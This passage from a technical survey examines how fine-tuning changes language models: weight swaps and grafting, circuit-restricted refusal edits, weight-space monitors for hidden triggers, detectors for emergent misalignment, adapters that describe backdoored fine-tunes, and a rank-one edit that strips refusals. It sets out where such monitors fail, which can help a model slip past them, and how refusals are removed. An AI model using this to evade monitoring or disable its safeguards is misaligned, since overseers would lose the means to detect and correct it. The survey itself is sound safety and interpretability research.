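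Even with this measure, testing every neuron takes days. Sun and colleagues therefore approximate the numerator. If $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change that fine-tuning made to weight $p$, then

$$F(M_{\text{orig}}^{c \leftarrow \text{ft}}, x) - F(M_{\text{orig}}, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p\, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{orig}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as a weight increases. The researcher can predict the effect of a swap by multiplying each weight's gradient by the change in that weight and adding up the products. One backward pass gives the gradients for all weights, so the researcher can score every component at once.

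In the example with A and B, B's output is always three times what A writes, so the approximation correctly predicts that a rise of 2 in A produces a rise of 6 in B. But if B did not respond to inputs below 1, the gradient in the original model, where A writes 0, would be zero. The approximation would then give A a score of zero, even though swapping A's weights would still restore the behaviour.

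The table compares the approximation with exact swaps, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for exact neuron swaps | Time for the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Sun and colleagues recommend using the approximation to screen components and exact swaps to confirm the candidates. Exact swaps can remove false candidates but can't recover components that the screen left out. In the two larger models, the approximate top 1,000 neurons left out about half of the true top 1,000, so a researcher should shortlist many more neurons than the final set will contain.

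### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

The six tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. The main example is an instruction to write the whole answer in capital letters. For this task, activation patching pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swaps pointed mostly to MLP neurons in early layers.

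Sun and colleagues then tested both groups. Switching off a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the original model brought back little of the behaviour. Switching off the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them brought back much more of the behaviour. After the anchor layer, neurons again had strong effects in both tests, whereas restoring heads brought back little. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons start the signal, middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. In the example above, the early neurons would be A and the middle-layer heads would be B.

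They also traced the connection backwards from each of the 20 most important heads, looking for neurons whose weight changes would push the head's input in the useful direction. For the best-matching head, 54% to 57% of the traced neurons were also on the list from the weight swaps, depending on the model. The average over all 20 heads was 34% to 37%. This overlap supports the idea that the early neurons feed the heads. But the tracing multiplies weight changes by a gradient, just as the approximate screen does, so some overlap would arise from the calculation itself, and tracing back from random heads would show how much.

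The practical test is more convincing because it uses written answers. Copying the weights of the top 5% of components into the original models restored a substantial part of their accuracy on the six tasks. Components chosen by weight swaps consistently did better than the same number chosen by activation patching.

Different instructions used partly different weights. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, the original model usually improved most on that instruction and less on the other five. The six instructions are a favourable sample, because they dropped the IFEval tasks for which they couldn't find a strong enough direction. The hierarchy therefore describes instructions that a single direction captures well. It comes from general instruction tuning, and a narrow fine-tune on bad advice may not produce the same one.

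### Changes that depend on each other

Copying one component's weights at a time tends to favour early components. To see why, suppose that fine-tuning also changed B from passing its input on unchanged to tripling it. A still goes from 0 to 2, so the output still goes from 0 to 6.

Copying A's weights into the original model now gives 2. Copying B's weights gives 0, because B has nothing to triple. Copying both gives 6. The separate effects add up to 2, so the other 4 requires both changes. Testing one component at a time would miss B, even though its new weights triple the final output.

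This problem affects components in later layers more, because they often depend on what earlier ones supply. Some of the importance of early neurons in the instruction-following results may come from the direction of the swap. A researcher can check this by also putting original weights back into the fine-tuned model. In the example with A and B, restoring B's original weights lowers the output from 6 to 2, and restoring A's lowers it to 0, so both changes are now visible. As with redundant heads, the researcher still has to swap components in groups to learn how the changes combine.

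Sun and colleagues saw signs of such combinations. No single early neuron accounted for the capital-letters behaviour, but switching off a fairly small group of them made it collapse abruptly. The later neurons' effects were more additive. Adding up single-neuron scores would therefore estimate the later group's effect reasonably well but the early group's poorly.

### Swapping weights token by token

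An ordinary weight swap uses the new weights at every token. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, swap weights separately at each token, a method they call *dynamic weight grafting*. It is the method behind the result on learned facts mentioned in the introduction. If $\gamma_c(t)$ is 1 where the researcher wants fine-tuned weights and 0 elsewhere, the weights of component $c$ at token $t$ are

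$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1, \\ \theta_c^{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0. \end{cases}$$

The model reads the prompt one token at a time. The program loads the chosen fine-tuned weights before each token and restores the originals afterwards. The keys and values computed at that token stay in the cache. Grafting changes only what the swapped components add, whereas replacing a whole residual stream vector would overwrite everything that earlier layers had written at that position.

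Nief and colleagues swapped weights to find out how models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning. They generated 1,000 records of invented films with real actors, described each record in several ways, and fine-tuned four small models (Gemma, Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and Pythia) on the descriptions. They then gave each model a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and checked whether the first token of the correct co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

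In the first experiment, the researchers used all the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the others. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token brought all four models close to their fully fine-tuned accuracy. The researchers identify two routes. In *enrichment*, the model adds information about the film to its representation of the actor while it reads the name, and the original weights can later extract that information. In *recall*, the fine-tuned weights at the last token retrieve the co-star from a name that the original model has processed.

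Either route could work alone for some facts. With recall alone, Gemma reached 53% accuracy, compared with 100% after full fine-tuning. With enrichment alone, GPT-2 XL reached 28%, although it had the strongest enrichment route of the four models. That low accuracy agrees with the finding that newly learned content depends mainly on the fine-tuned weights when the model answers. Because the actor's name opens the sentence, grafting at the name has much the same effect as giving the original model the fine-tuned model's cache for it.

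Nief and colleagues then used fine-tuned weights at every token except the actor's name and the last token. Accuracy in all four models fell to nearly zero, about the same as in the original models, so the models needed fine-tuned weights at one or both of those two tokens. The tokens in between also contributed in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, where using fine-tuned weights everywhere except the name worked much better than using them only at the last token.

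The accuracy measure is generous. In one example, Gemma with only the last token grafted gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct name, "Uta", 0.8%. This counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. The 53% therefore means that the fine-tuned weights often made the correct name more likely, but the model would often have written a different one.

To find the components responsible for recall, Nief and colleagues had to separate the new facts from the general skill of completing such sentences. They used the *reversal curse*, which means that a model trained only on sentences in which actor A comes before actor B usually can't answer when asked about B first. They trained one model on both orders and another on a single order, then grafted weights from the first into the second at the last token. Grafting only the MLPs and the matrix that writes the attention heads' output to the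 residual stream worked nearly as well as grafting all the attention and MLP weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the attention output matrix cut accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

The rest of attention may still matter, because both models had already learned to handle such sentences. A further experiment started from the pretrained model and took attention weights from a model trained on the same kind of sentence about different actors. Gemma reached 63% and Llama 34% with those weights at the actor's name and the last token, and the fact-specific MLPs and output matrices at the last token only. The attention weights could therefore help retrieve these facts without having been trained on them.

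### Editing only a located circuit

A weight swap reuses changes that training has already made. In *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead located a circuit and then trained only its weights, aiming to make chat models refuse harmful requests in a chosen category, such as crime or legal advice, while still answering harmless ones.

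They began with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. Using gradients, they scored parts of each MLP's output by their influence on whether the model starts to refuse or comply, and kept the highest-scoring fraction in every layer. These parts hold less than 5% of the model's weights. They then trained two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, updating only those weights. One copy learned to refuse and the other to comply. If $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ are the weights of the two copies, the edited model has weights

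$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting the second copy cancels changes that both kinds of training produce.

For Llama-3.2-3B and crime, the edit raised refusals of harmful requests from 25.4% to 80.4%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 0.6% to 1.8%. A similar edit spread over all the weights raised refusals of harmful requests to 80.8%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones to 37.4%.

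Kasliwal and colleagues also tested two of the edited models on SORRY-Bench, a separate benchmark of unsafe requests. Overall refusals rose from 62.7% to between 66.4% and 86.4% for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the category of the edit, and from 67.7% to between 70.5% and 83.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. Refusals also rose outside the edited category. The crime edit raised Gemma's refusals of requests in the legal category from 20% to 80%. Kasliwal and colleagues welcome this as transfer, but it also means that an edit confined to a small circuit can have effects beyond its target category. Training Gemma to refuse hateful requests had an unwanted effect, lowering its refusals of crime requests from 75.6% to 69.4%. Some of these tests are small. The legal figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 prompts.

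The most informative control trained the lowest-scoring parts of the MLPs instead of the highest-scoring ones. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Category | Gemma, circuit | Gemma, lowest-scoring parts | Llama, circuit | Llama, lowest-scoring parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2 / 1.2 | 91.0 / 12.8 | 80.4 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
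| Hate | 86.4 / 1.0 | 89.2 / 1.6 | 79.2 / 1.0 | 59.0 / 1.2 |
| Health | 47.2 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 36.4 | 34.4 / 3.4 | 21.0 / 1.3 |
| Legal | 24.4 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 37.6 | 27.8 / 4.8 | 7.6 / 0.2 |
| Sexual content | 93.8 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 15.4 | 52.0 / 6.2 | 12.8 / 1.0 |

Kasliwal and colleagues say that the control edit failed to induce refusal in Llama, citing refusal rates of 7.6% to 21.0%. That range omits crime, where the control edit produced more refusals than the circuit edit did, and hate, where it raised the rate from 44.2% to 59.0%. In Gemma, the control edit induced refusal in every category. Training can evidently install refusal in weights that the search ranked as least relevant.

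Their better argument is that the circuit edit is more selective. For crime, both edits produced high refusal rates in both models, but the circuit edit caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests. For hate in Gemma, the two edits barely differed. The health and legal results for Gemma are hard to judge because the control edit was much stronger, and a weaker control edit would probably have caused fewer refusals of harmless requests too. Adjusting $\alpha$ until both edits produce the same refusal rate on harmful requests would make the comparison fair.

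These experiments show that changing the located weights is enough to add refusal and that, at least for crime, they are a good place to add it selectively. They don't show that the model's existing refusals depended on those weights, or that ordinary safety training would have changed them. The researchers froze everything else, so the new behaviour had to come from the circuit. Nief and colleagues cite two earlier papers that raise the same doubt about edits to factual knowledge, since such edits seem to work in many parts of a language model.

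Other results suggest that it matters which weights are trained. In *Not How Many, But Which*, training random subsets had almost no effect on predictions. But that study rewarded correct mathematics, while Kasliwal and colleagues trained models to imitate short refusals, which may be much easier to learn. A more direct test of the original mechanism would take a model that had been through ordinary refusal training and restore the old weights in the located circuit. If this removed the refusals, and restoring other sets of weights of the same size did not, then the training had relied on changes in the circuit.

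### Mixed weights and misleading anchors

Swapping weights creates a model that neither training run produced, and its parts may not work well together. Nief and colleagues found that grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on punctuation or common words such as "the". They suspect that the mixed features leave the model uncertain, so it defaults to words that are frequent in all contexts. If a swap fails to restore a behaviour, the swapped weights may not carry it, or the swap may have broken the model. Testing the model on unrelated skills helps to tell which.

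A mixture can also outperform both of its sources. Sun and colleagues used their restoration scores to combine a Llama-2-13B model tuned for instructions with one tuned for code, favouring each model in the components where it scored higher. The combined model scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 35.5% for the instruction model and 23.6% for the code model. This is useful for building models but complicates explanation. If a mixture can follow instructions better than the model assumed to have supplied the skill, we can't use its performance to measure how much of the skill the copied weights contained.

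The anchor can fail even when the mixture works normally. Some weights may restore the chosen direction without restoring the behaviour, while others may produce the behaviour in a way the direction doesn't capture. In the bad-medical-advice model, for example, the average-difference direction affected the answer margins far more than the written answers. A weight search anchored to this direction would favour weights that restore it, but these might install little of the bad advice. Grading written answers after the final swap would reveal the mistake but wouldn't recover the weights the search had discarded.

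## Reading behaviour from the weight difference

Researchers must notice a behaviour before they can use a weight swap to explain it. A weight-space probe starts from the weight difference, so in principle it could reveal a behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. The main obstacle is that the effect of a weight change depends on the model's input.

### What a rank-one update adds

If fine-tuning changes a matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the matrix's output for an input $x$ changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + \Delta W x$. In the simplest case the update has rank one, so it is the product of two vectors, $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$. Then

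$$\Delta W x = b\,(a^\top x) = (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

As with the rank-1 adapter discussed earlier, the direction is always $b$. The amount is $a \cdot x$, which measures how far the input points along $a$. Suppose that $a = (1, 0)$, so that only the first coordinate of the input matters:

| Context | Input $x$ | $a \cdot x$ | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training context | (3, 1) | 3 | $3b$ |
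| New context P | (2.5, −1) | 2.5 | $2.5b$ |
| New context Q | (0.2, 4) | 0.2 | $0.2b$ |

If adding $b$ makes harmful advice more likely, the same weights produce most of that effect in context P and almost none in context Q. For an input of (−2, 1), they would add $-2b$, which pushes the model away from harmful advice.

The weight difference alone doesn't determine the effect of an update in a new context. Someone could calculate $a$ and $b$ exactly from it and still not know whether a question about marriage resembles P or Q, because that depends on the activations the rest of the network produces for the question. Even the right multiple of $b$ is only a change inside one layer, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

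### When a weight change acts like an activation shift

It would be convenient to treat an update as a fixed shift in the activations, like a steering vector. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely the two correspond inside an MLP. Using the gate, up and down matrices, the MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h),$$

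where $\phi$ is a function such as SiLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If fine-tuning makes small changes to all three matrices, the output changes by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h) \odot (\Delta W_g h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u h)\big].$$

A small shift $\Delta h$ in the MLP's input produces the same bracketed terms, with $W_g \Delta h$ in place of $\Delta W_g h$ and $W_u \Delta h$ in place of $\Delta W_u h$, but no term corresponding to $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. Steering before the MLP can therefore miss changes to the down matrix, which steering after the MLP can include. Every term also contains $h$ or $m$, so the shift that matches a given update varies with the input.

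The formula is a *first-order* approximation, which ignores products of two changes. If a neuron's gate gives 2 and its up value is 3, their product is 6. When fine-tuning raises both by 0.1, the product rises by 0.51 and the approximation gives 0.5. When fine-tuning raises both by 1, the product rises by 6 but the approximation gives only 5. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is local and may fail for large changes.

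They also trained small adapters that shift the residual stream after every layer by an amount that depends on the current activations. Average accuracy on six benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. When they trained one fixed vector per layer instead, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. A fixed shift can evidently reproduce much of the effect of fine-tuning on a familiar task. But the researchers trained these shifts directly rather than calculating them from a weight difference, and they measured benchmark accuracy. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a shift calculated from $\Delta W$ would predict behaviour in a new context.

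### Singular directions as alarms

An update of higher rank is a sum of rank-one pieces. *Singular value decomposition* finds a convenient set of them:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i.$$

The $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the $u_i$. In each piece, $v_i$ serves as $a$, $u_i$ serves as $b$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength.

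*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes using the strongest of these directions to monitor a fine-tuned model's activations. A researcher subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, decomposes the difference for each matrix and keeps the top few directions. The researcher then runs the model on ordinary prompts and records the usual range of activity along each direction. The monitor flags any later prompt that pushes activity outside that range. This method requires both sets of weights and some harmless text, but no training data and no example of the bad behaviour. It is attractive for finding a hidden trigger because a prompt with the trigger may activate a direction that ordinary prompts hardly activate.

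A weaker piece of the update can matter more than a stronger one in a given context. Suppose an update has one piece of strength 3 that responds to the first coordinate of the input and another of strength 1 that responds to the second. For the training input (3, 1), the pieces contribute 9 and 1. For context Q, with input (0.2, 4), they contribute 0.6 and 4. A monitor that kept only the stronger piece would miss most of what the update does in Q.

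The monitor's location also matters because activity along $u_i$ in the residual stream may come from other components, including ones that fine-tuning left unchanged. If the original model already used $u_i$ for refusals, for example, every ordinary refusal would show up as activity along it. The value $\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)$, measured at the matrix's input, is exactly what the piece adds along $u_i$.

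False alarms add up when a monitor covers many directions. Ten directions for each of two matrices in 28 layers make 560 detectors. If each gives a false alarm on one ordinary prompt in a thousand, independently of the others, at least one will go off on 43% of ordinary prompts. The researcher therefore has to set the threshold for the monitor as a whole and test it on harmless prompts unlike those used for calibration. Otherwise a question in an unfamiliar language might set it off just because it is unusual.

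Behaviours that spread widely create the opposite problem. If a model already mentions goblins in half of its ordinary answers, the calibration data will include goblins, and the monitor will treat them as normal. Calibrating on the original model's activations would reduce this. Without that step, the method suits a narrow behaviour with a rare trigger much better than a broad one such as emergent misalignment.

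### Comparing an update with a known behaviour

A singular direction has no label. One way to supply one is to build a *contrastive weight vector* for a known behaviour and measure how closely a new update resembles that vector.

The researchers who developed this method began by giving a model simple questions under a system prompt that asked for a trait, such as evil, and then under a prompt that asked for its opposite. They removed the system prompts and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers. If $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ are the resulting weights, the contrastive vector is $w = \theta^+ - \theta^-$. As in Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal edits, the subtraction cancels changes that both copies share. The similarity between $w$ and a new weight difference $\tau$ is their cosine,

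$$\cos(\tau, w) = \frac{\langle \tau, w \rangle}{\lVert \tau \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\langle \tau, w \rangle$ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products.

The researchers compared weight updates from emergent-misalignment datasets with updates from control datasets. With a few exceptions, an update's cosine similarity with an evil vector showed which kind of dataset had produced it, so they didn't need to find a prompt on which the model misbehaved. They built some evil vectors from personality questions and others from emergent-misalignment data. The personality-question vectors are the harder test, because vectors built from emergent-misalignment data may capture other features that such datasets share.

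The control datasets provide some evidence about false alarms, but an auditor would face a much wider range of harmless updates. The researchers call the monitoring evidence preliminary and doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number would be very useful in practice. The method worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The researchers also expect it to fail if misalignment comes from flexible reasoning while the model answers, rather than from a misaligned persona that training has strengthened.

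There is separate evidence that the vectors affect behaviour. Adding them to a model, called weight steering, changed traits such as sycophancy and often worked in less familiar settings than activation steering did. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on arithmetic questions in which the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested it with suggestions that were always wrong. Weight steering counteracted the effects of this training better than activation steering did. However, a vector that changes a behaviour when added may still be a poor detector of other updates that produce it.

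The algebra shows one reason for this. For two rank-one updates, $b_1 a_1^\top$ and $b_2 a_2^\top$, the cosine of the updates is the product of two cosines:

$$\cos(\tau, w) = \cos(a_1, a_2)\,\cos(b_1, b_2).$$

Suppose both updates add the same harmful direction, $b_1 = b_2$, but one responds to $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and the other to $a_2 = (0, 1)$. The cosine between the updates is zero, even though they add the same behaviour in different contexts. A low cosine can therefore mean that training added a different behaviour, or that it added the same one with a different trigger.

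Ordinary training data can also lower the cosine between the update and $w$. If an update moves one unit along $w$ and ten units at right angles to it, the cosine is only about 0.1, even though the harmful part is as large as it would be alone. Reporting the update's length along $w$ too would help, but the researcher would still need harmless updates of similar size to decide what length is suspicious.

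### Training an adapter to describe the change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents *Diff Interpretation Tuning* (DIT), which trains an adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe, in words rather than with a number, what its fine-tuning changed.

To produce weight differences with known labels, they first trained a separate rank-1 adapter for each of 4,760 topics, such as the NBA. Each adapter made the model bring up that adapter's topic in its answers, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. To keep the behaviour this narrow, they penalised any departure from the original model's output when the code was wrong or missing.

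They then trained one further adapter, of rank 16, on 4,660 of the weight differences. At each step they attached it to one of the fine-tuned models, asked what topic the model had been trained on, and adjusted only the new adapter to make the right answer more likely. If $\Delta W_i$ is the $i$-th weight difference, $y_i$ its topic and $q$ the question, the new adapter $A$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{W + \Delta W_i + A}(y_i \mid q).$$

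Finally, they attached the finished adapter to the 100 models left out of its training. A language model judged how close each reported topic was to the true one, from 1 (minimal relationship) to 5 (nearly identical). For Qwen3-4B, the average scores were:

| Trigger for the hidden topic | DIT | Asking the model directly | Guessing from 20 ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret code, as in DIT's training | 4.76 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
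| Invisible character at the start | 4.66 | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| Invisible character at a random position | 4.58 | 1.23 | 2.31 |

DIT identified the topics without being given the triggers, and it still worked when the triggers were new to it. GPT-5.1, which could question both the original and fine-tuned models, did worse than guesses based on 20 ordinary answers. Allowing it 100 queries for Qwen3-4B didn't help much. The DIT adapter also worked on LoRA updates of higher rank than those it was trained on. With full fine-tuning, it still did well on Gemma3-4B but lost some accuracy on Qwen3-4B.

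In another experiment, each weight difference came from training on 100 invented news stories that all expanded the same headline, which never appeared in the stories. A new DIT adapter, trained on 8,760 such differences, had to recover the headline, and scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. But neither adapter could do the other's job. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B:

| DIT adapter | Models with hidden topics | Models trained on news |
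|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The results for Gemma3-4B were similar. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training sets and suggest that more varied examples might help. For now, an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter.

The main test also can't measure false alarms, because all 100 test models had a hidden topic. The adapter's training examples always named one too, so it was never trained to report that there was none. Its poor results on the news models suggest that it gives worthless answers about unfamiliar kinds of update. A proper test would include models fine-tuned on ordinary data and count how often DIT reports a hidden topic in them.

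The most serious failure for explaining spread is that DIT did not recover the triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models. Random guessing would get about one right in a thousand. An auditor would therefore learn what the model had been trained to talk about, but not when it would do so. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding an input that sets off a behaviour may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour, much as it is harder to guess a password than to read what the program prints after the right one. In rank-one terms, DIT recovered something like $b$ but not $a$, though the comparison is loose because recognising a code may involve many layers.

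DIT may not read the weights directly either, because its adapter runs inside the fine-tuned model and could be interpreting the activations that the changed weights produce. Goel and colleagues leave this question open, and also note that the adapter might interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

### Weight change and behavioural effect

Probes that start with the largest weight changes rely on the assumption that those changes are relevant to the behaviour. The 17-head study of bad medical advice seems to contradict that assumption. It ranked components by how much the adapter had changed them and by how much patching them affected the answers. The rank correlation was −0.167, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), so components with larger weight changes tended, if anything, to have slightly smaller effects.

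But patching finds the components that carry the behaviour, and their weights may be unchanged, as in the earlier example with A and B. According to the paper, the adapter changed only the down-projections of the MLPs. If so, we would expect a weak correlation even if those changes caused the whole behaviour.

That description is hard to reconcile with the search, which shortlisted the 200 components with the largest weight changes and ended with 17 attention heads. The model has 224 blocks of MLP neurons, so if the adapter had changed every down-projection, the shortlist should have consisted entirely of MLP blocks. Heads could have entered it if the adapter covered only some layers, leaving unchanged components to fill the remaining places, or if the adapter changed attention weights after all. The adapter's settings list the matrices it modifies, so they are worth checking before interpreting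 the −0.167.

The shortlist may also have weakened the correlation. The author measured individual effects only for the 200 shortlisted components, so the correlation presumably covers those rather than all 1,008. Selecting on one variable usually weakens its correlation with another. If weight change and effect followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 across all components, the correlation within the top fifth by weight change would be only about 0.26.

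This kind of selection would not by itself turn a positive correlation negative. Mixing heads with MLP blocks could, if MLP blocks had larger weight changes but smaller effects than heads, even if the correlation were positive within each type. A better test would measure a random sample of all components, report heads and MLP blocks separately, and use weight swaps to measure effects. Until such a test is done, the figure is a good reason not to use weight change as a shortcut for finding carriers, but it is weak evidence about which changes caused the behaviour.

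### An edit that stayed while refusals came back

Even if a probe identifies a weight change correctly, later training can alter what the change does. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made a known edit to five chat models and then fine-tuned them. Their main edit reduced refusals of harmful requests. With $d$ as a direction of length one associated with refusal, the full version changes each matrix that writes to the residual stream by

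$$\Delta W = -d\,d^\top W.$$

This rank-one update, with $b = -d$ and $a = W^\top d$, removes whatever the matrix would have added along $d$. The researchers used it for three Llama models and used a weaker version, adjusted layer by layer, for Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B.

They then fine-tuned every weight of the edited models on about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimated that only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. They also gave unedited models the same training. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

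| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Unedited, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 |

Fine-tuning raised the average refusal rate of the edited models from 6% to 61%. To find out whether it had simply undone the edit, Glass and colleagues compared the edit $E$ with the later update $U$:

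$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2}.$$

This is 1 if fine-tuning cancels the edit and 0 if the update has no component that opposes it. Across 20 runs, which also covered an edit for shorter answers and a second kind of training, the largest value was 0.79%, in the SOLAR run, where refusals returned to their original rate. Training changed the weights along the refusal direction $d$ nearly three times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed.

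Fine-tuning removed less of the edit's effect than a comparison with the original models suggests. Glass and colleagues calculate that refusal removal lost 69% of its effect on average. But after the same fine-tuning, the unedited models refused 94% of requests and the edited ones 61%. Even SOLAR refused 17 percentage points less often than its unedited counterpart, so the edit probably still had some effect.

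When the researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward model in other runs, refusals stayed at an average of 7%. Those runs used different data and settings, so they don't show that reinforcement learning preserves such edits better. The edit for shorter answers also kept its effect after both kinds of training in most models. Glass and colleagues suggest that an edit loses its effect when training works against it, though they didn't test this by varying the number of refusals in the data.

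Weight-space probes could mislead here in two ways. Someone who probed for the edit would find it almost intact in all five models and might conclude that they still rarely refused harmful requests. Someone who took the reversed edit as the reference for refusal and compared the later update with it would find almost no similarity and miss the return of refusals. The reversal measure uses the same inner product as the cosine in the contrastive method. A contrastive vector made by training a model to refuse might resemble the later update more closely, but the experiment didn't include one.

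Glass and colleagues don't know how the refusals came back. They measured only the attention-output and MLP down-projection matrices, where they had made the edit, so the changes responsible could also lie in the weights that compute queries, keys and values. Restoring the pre-fine-tuning weights in one group of components at a time, and checking whether refusals fall again, would help locate these changes.

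## Checking the explanation in new contexts

A circuit explains how a fine-tuned behaviour spreads only if intervening on it also works in the contexts the behaviour has spread to. Most circuit searches use prompts from a single context, and an intervention that restores good behaviour on those prompts may fail on others.

One reason to check the explanation in new contexts is that a search scoring hundreds of components on a few dozen prompts tends to pick some that scored well on those prompts by chance. If 1,000 components had no effect and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the best one would typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

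The circuit can also be correct for the context where it was found but not for others. A fine-tuned model might use one set of heads to give bad advice about medicine and a partly different set to give bad advice about marriage. Or a head that has no effect on medical questions might produce the behaviour on other topics, so that replacing the heads used for medical questions no longer removes it.

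### An order for the tests

The researcher should choose the list of components before testing and not change it afterwards. The usual measurement controls, such as coherence checks and a blinded judge, apply at every step.

1. Try new prompts from the same context. This catches components that the search picked by luck. The 17-head study passed this test on its held-out medical questions.
2. Try new contexts in which the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour. Where the behaviour never appeared, there is nothing to repair. Report the share of the gap restored separately for each context.
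3. In each new context, compare the circuit with random sets that have the same number of components in each layer.
4. Run a same-answer control, which copies activations from a prompt that leads to the same answer for a different reason. To test a refusal circuit, for example, the donor could be a prompt that the model declines because it lacks information. If those activations restore refusal of harmful requests equally well, the patch supplies the answer and not the judgment behind it.
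5. Find a rival circuit of equal size, using another search method or other prompts. If the two do equally well, the researcher needs an experiment on which they disagree.

The first two tests come before the others because they require only more answers from the patched model, and a circuit that fails them may not be worth testing further.

### Heads that pass three tests and fail the fourth

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) reports a stress test that shows why success within a prompt is not enough. The test examined attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It used 25 prompts for each of five kinds of simple problem: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), ordering dates, and clock times. Factual questions served as a control.

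Quirke ran four tests on the heads. He tested whether the model depends on a head by setting the head's output to zero and checking whether this hurt performance on one kind of problem more than on the others. He tested whether the task is decodable by training a simple probe to read it from the head's activations. He tested repair by switching the head off and then restoring its normal activation on the same prompt. Finally, he tested transfer by copying the activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into a matched prompt that asks for the opposite one. If the head holds the operation, the model should then perform the copied operation.

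In Qwen, switching off five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time problems by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop for any other kind of problem was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% at the answer tokens. It seemed plausible that this head carried information about whether to add or subtract hours.

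Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but the rise was larger, at 1.338, in the *same-computation control*, where both prompts asked for the same operation and differed only in surface details. Impossible answers also became more likely. The patch had carried over general information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add.

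The other controls were same-answer prompts, random patches of matched size, and a patch of each prompt's own activation into itself, which should have no effect. Quirke lists eight representative heads or sets of heads that pass the first three tests but fail the fourth. Some had almost no effect when copied, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and the rest had effects that the controls matched.

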